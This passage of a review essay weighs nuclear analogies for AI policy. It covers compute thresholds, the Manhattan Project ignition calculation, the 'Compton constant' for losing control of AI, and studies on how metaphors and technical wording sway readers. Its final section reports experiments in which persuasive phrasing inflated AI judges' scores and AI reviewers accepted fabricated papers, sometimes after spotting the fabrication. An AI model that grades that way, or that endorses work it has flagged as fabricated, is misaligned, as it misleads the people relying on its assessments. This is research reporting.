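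Hatz lists other differences: software is easy to copy, private companies lead AI development, and countries don't agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima. For these reasons, most studies that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also stress the limits of the IAEA model. However, one study of arms control argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty if they focused on computer chips.

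The review shows that people can use nuclear history without copying nuclear policy. It can't show that nuclear comparisons lead to better advice than comparisons with aviation or medicine, because it includes only works that draw on the nuclear domain. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check how often its lessons hold.

### Compute thresholds

The closest parallel to uranium is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and a 2025 California law uses the same number.

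Compute is a physical quantity on a ratio scale, and anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can estimate it. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives about 6 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 6 × 10²⁴ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, both below the European threshold.

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. That figure comes from the physics of bombs. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is close to the compute used to train the largest models when lawmakers were negotiating the Act, and isn't based on a theory of how AI causes harm.

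Because of scaling laws, models above the threshold are usually more capable than models below it that were built in similar ways at about the same time. The threshold predicts capability less well as methods change. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. A month later its developers released R1, a reasoning model built on it, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests with compute of about a third of the European threshold.

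A fixed compute threshold also allows more capable models over time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Hatz reports that supporters of controlling compute acknowledge two further limits of the uranium comparison: chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once somebody releases a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training.

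Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and regulators can then look more closely at the few models above the threshold. The European law allows for mistakes in both directions, since a company can argue that its large model is safe and the European Commission can designate a smaller one as risky. Compute is an imperfect measure, but using it this way is sensible. Researchers could check how well the filter works by giving new models above and below the threshold the same tests of dangerous abilities and counting how many the threshold misclassifies.

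### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project is also an example of physicists calculating the risk of a catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can form different nuclei and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until its nuclei reacted too, spreading the reaction around the world.

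*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the reasoning, which Teller and two colleagues set out in a classified report in 1946. The fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from fast electrons, which give off X-rays. Ordinary air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react, so Teller and colleagues chose assumptions that made ignition more likely. In one version, they assumed that nuclei react whenever they come within touching distance. Even so, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature, and the reaction would die out. The ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the safety factor, was about 1.6 at its lowest.

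The lowest ratio occurs slightly above 116 billion kelvins, whereas bombs heat the air to a few million. A rough calculation shows how far out of reach that temperature is. The smallest ball of air that could keep enough of the reaction's energy inside has a radius of about 60 metres and contains some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 116 billion kelvins each nucleus has an average energy of 2.4 × 10⁻¹² joules, so heating the nuclei alone takes

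4 × 10³¹ × 2.4 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 10²⁰ J.

Fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules. The bomb would therefore have to fission more than a million kilograms, compared with about one kilogram in the first test, Trinity.

Physicists went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945 without data on the reaction. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure it and found that the nuclei reacted less readily than Teller and colleagues had assumed. The measurement could have overturned their conclusion. They had asked for further work because the argument was complex and experimental data was lacking.

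### Where "three in a million" came from

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine article after interviewing Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In a passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton says he would have stopped if the chances of ignition had proved higher than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was thus a limit on acceptable risk, although a popular story says Compton approved the test after learning that these were the odds. The surviving calculation gives a ratio of losses to gains, which is not a probability.

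Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the idea of assigning odds to ignition. Bethe (1946) had publicly discussed the fear of ignition 13 years before Buck's article. When a radiation physicist revived the figure in 1975, Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said Compton had never seen the calculations.

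However, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, but finds it unjustifiable. These accounts are compatible, since Compton may well have named a limit that no calculation could be compared with.

The figure of three in a million has changed in retelling. Horgan's article and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* both give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students, calls the story apocryphal and raises the figure tenfold, to 3 × 10⁻⁵. *Superintelligence Strategy* keeps three in a million but calls it a "6σ" threshold, which matches a convention in factory quality control. In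 a normal distribution, three in a million corresponds to about 4.5 standard deviations.

Bethe was right to be certain about nitrogen, but expert calculations can leave something out. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. The chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose there had been 1 chance in 1,000 that the ignition argument was seriously wrong, and 1 chance in 100 of disaster if it was. The risk would then have been 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, even though the calculation showed that ignition was impossible.

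### The Compton constant

Tegmark and colleagues use the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of a powerful AI. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it before they build a superintelligent system. He estimates it at about 90 percent, using a simplified model whose inputs nobody can yet measure for such a system.

The name suggests more precision than the concept has, because the probability of losing control depends on who builds the system and how. Tegmark and colleagues similarly write that policy and design could make dangerous situations less frequent. They also propose a "control half-life", borrowed from radioactive decay. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent every year, the half-life is about 6.6 years. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which is true of a radioactive nucleus but doubtful for AI, because the systems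 become more capable and their developers learn from accidents.

A larger difference is that Teller and colleagues knew which gains and losses to compare, and the most uncertain one could later be checked with an accelerator. Researchers have no accepted equation for loss of control that lists the quantities they would have to measure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes public estimates of catastrophe as best guesses, with no scientific method for making them. These estimates aren't always of the same thing, because some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

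Asking for a number is still reasonable, because a company that gives one has to state assumptions that others can criticise. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that society should accept a risk near Compton's three in a million, not one of 10 percent or more. In many cases, a rough estimate would be enough to apply that limit. An estimated risk of even 1 percent would be more than 3,000 times the limit, and a better calculation would be unlikely to bring it under. But nobody now has a method for showing that a superintelligent AI meets such a limit.

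### Do analogies widen the options or fix the answer?

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even if it doesn't supply a policy to copy, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence, shows them past failures to avoid and opens bold ideas to discussion. For example, a 2024 study takes the idea of international control behind the Baruch Plan and applies it to AI. That idea would be easier to dismiss if no government had ever proposed it.

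Critics think the choice of analogy settles much of AI policy before the debate begins. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call this the "analogy trap". If regulators regard AI as a product, they check its safety when it enters the market; if they regard it as a platform, they moderate content; and if they regard it as infrastructure, they require tests and certificates. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues grant that institutions normally learn by analogy. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, but this also comes with a set of rules, the separation of powers. Most of their examples come from law, while Sinha's, such as "hallucination" and "neural network", come from psychology and biology.

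The 43 studies in Hatz's review give the defenders some support, since many of them start from a nuclear policy and conclude that it would not work for AI. Specialists wrote those studies after spending months on the comparison. Experiments on how wording affects people who read a text for a few minutes have mostly used terms from outside physics.

### Irrelevant equations and deeper-sounding explanations

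In 2012 the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts. He had added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated psychology paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The abstract with the equation got the higher rating from 62 percent of people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 46 percent of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

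If the equation had made no difference, both shares should have been close to 50 percent. With 84 people in the first group, chance alone would produce 62 percent or more about one time in 50, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The equation did not come from physics and made no sense in its new setting, whereas most borrowed equations have at least some connection with their subject.

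Deena Weisberg and colleagues had found something similar with neuroscience in 2008. They asked 81 people without special training to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings on a scale from −3 to +3. Some explanations included a remark about the brain that explained nothing. The bad explanations scored −0.73 without the remark and +0.16 with it, while the good ones scored about 0.9 either way. Experts in neuroscience did not rate the bad explanations higher when they included the remark.

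In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested whether irrelevant information makes explanations more appealing only when it concerns the brain. They wrote explanations in fields from physics to social science and added irrelevant information from a more basic level, such as physics in chemistry explanations and chemistry in biology explanations. Students and online participants preferred the versions with the extra information, though they still rated good explanations above bad ones. The physics terms in the chemistry explanations were used literally, not as metaphors for society or AI.

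A 2020 study by Anthony Evans and colleagues was closer to the borrowing of physics terms. The researchers replaced some of the words in real physical laws with others from a physics glossary, producing impressive-sounding nonsense. People who found these statements truthful also tended to see depth in vague spiritual ones, which shows that readers differ in how easily such language fools them. The study had no plain version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much a physics term adds to an otherwise sensible argument.

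### Metaphors for crime and for AI

In 2011, in the best-known experiments on policy metaphors, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described rising crime in an invented city, Addison, as either a wild beast or a virus. The statistics were the same in both versions. Roughly seven in ten readers of the beast version proposed stronger policing and punishment, compared with a little over half of readers of the virus version. The others mostly proposed social reforms. Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them.

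In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, which included a version without a metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had shifted since their first studies, so the list of policies needed recalibrating, and they reported the effect again. Adjusting a measure after a failed replication is legitimate if the new version passes a new test, but an effect that depends on such adjustments is probably small. Research on other metaphors also suggests that the effect is small. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled earlier experiments and found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes, which is about the difference between 46.5 and 53.5 percent of readers agreeing.

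In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues tested names for AI systems in two studies, of 397 and 622 people. Calling the same kind of system an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence" changed how complex it seemed and how much people trusted it. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people plan a trip with a chatbot that a human secretly operated. People who had read a description suggesting low competence, such as a comparison with a toddler, were more willing to keep using it than those who expected a trained professional. Before using a system, however, people were more attracted to one that sounded competent, so a metaphor's effect can reverse once they have used it.

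Myra Cheng and colleagues instead collected Americans' own metaphors for AI, in more than 12,000 responses over a year. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like during that time. None of the three projects used physics terms or tested whether nuclear wording changes support for AI laws. Their results make such an effect plausible but don't measure its size.

### AI reviewers and technical wording

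Researchers increasingly use language models to grade answers and review papers, so impressive wording could also mislead machines. Yerin Hwang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding persuasive phrases, such as flattery and appeals to authority, to mathematical solutions without changing the mathematics. The phrases raised the scores that AI judges gave to wrong solutions by up to 8 percent on average. Larger models were not much more resistant.

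Also in 2025, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI system write research papers with invented results and submitted them to AI reviewers. Some papers exaggerated their gains, while others relied on a display of statistics or on proofs with hidden gaps. The reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of the papers, and exaggerated gains worked best.

Both projects used models that are now old, and neither tested physics terms or changed the technical vocabulary alone. Eriksson's design would isolate the effect of technical vocabulary by adding one irrelevant equation, or a phrase such as "phase transition", to half of a set of papers and comparing the scores. Jiang and colleagues' reviewers often pointed out signs of fabrication and then recommended the paper anyway, a problem that better detection would not fix.
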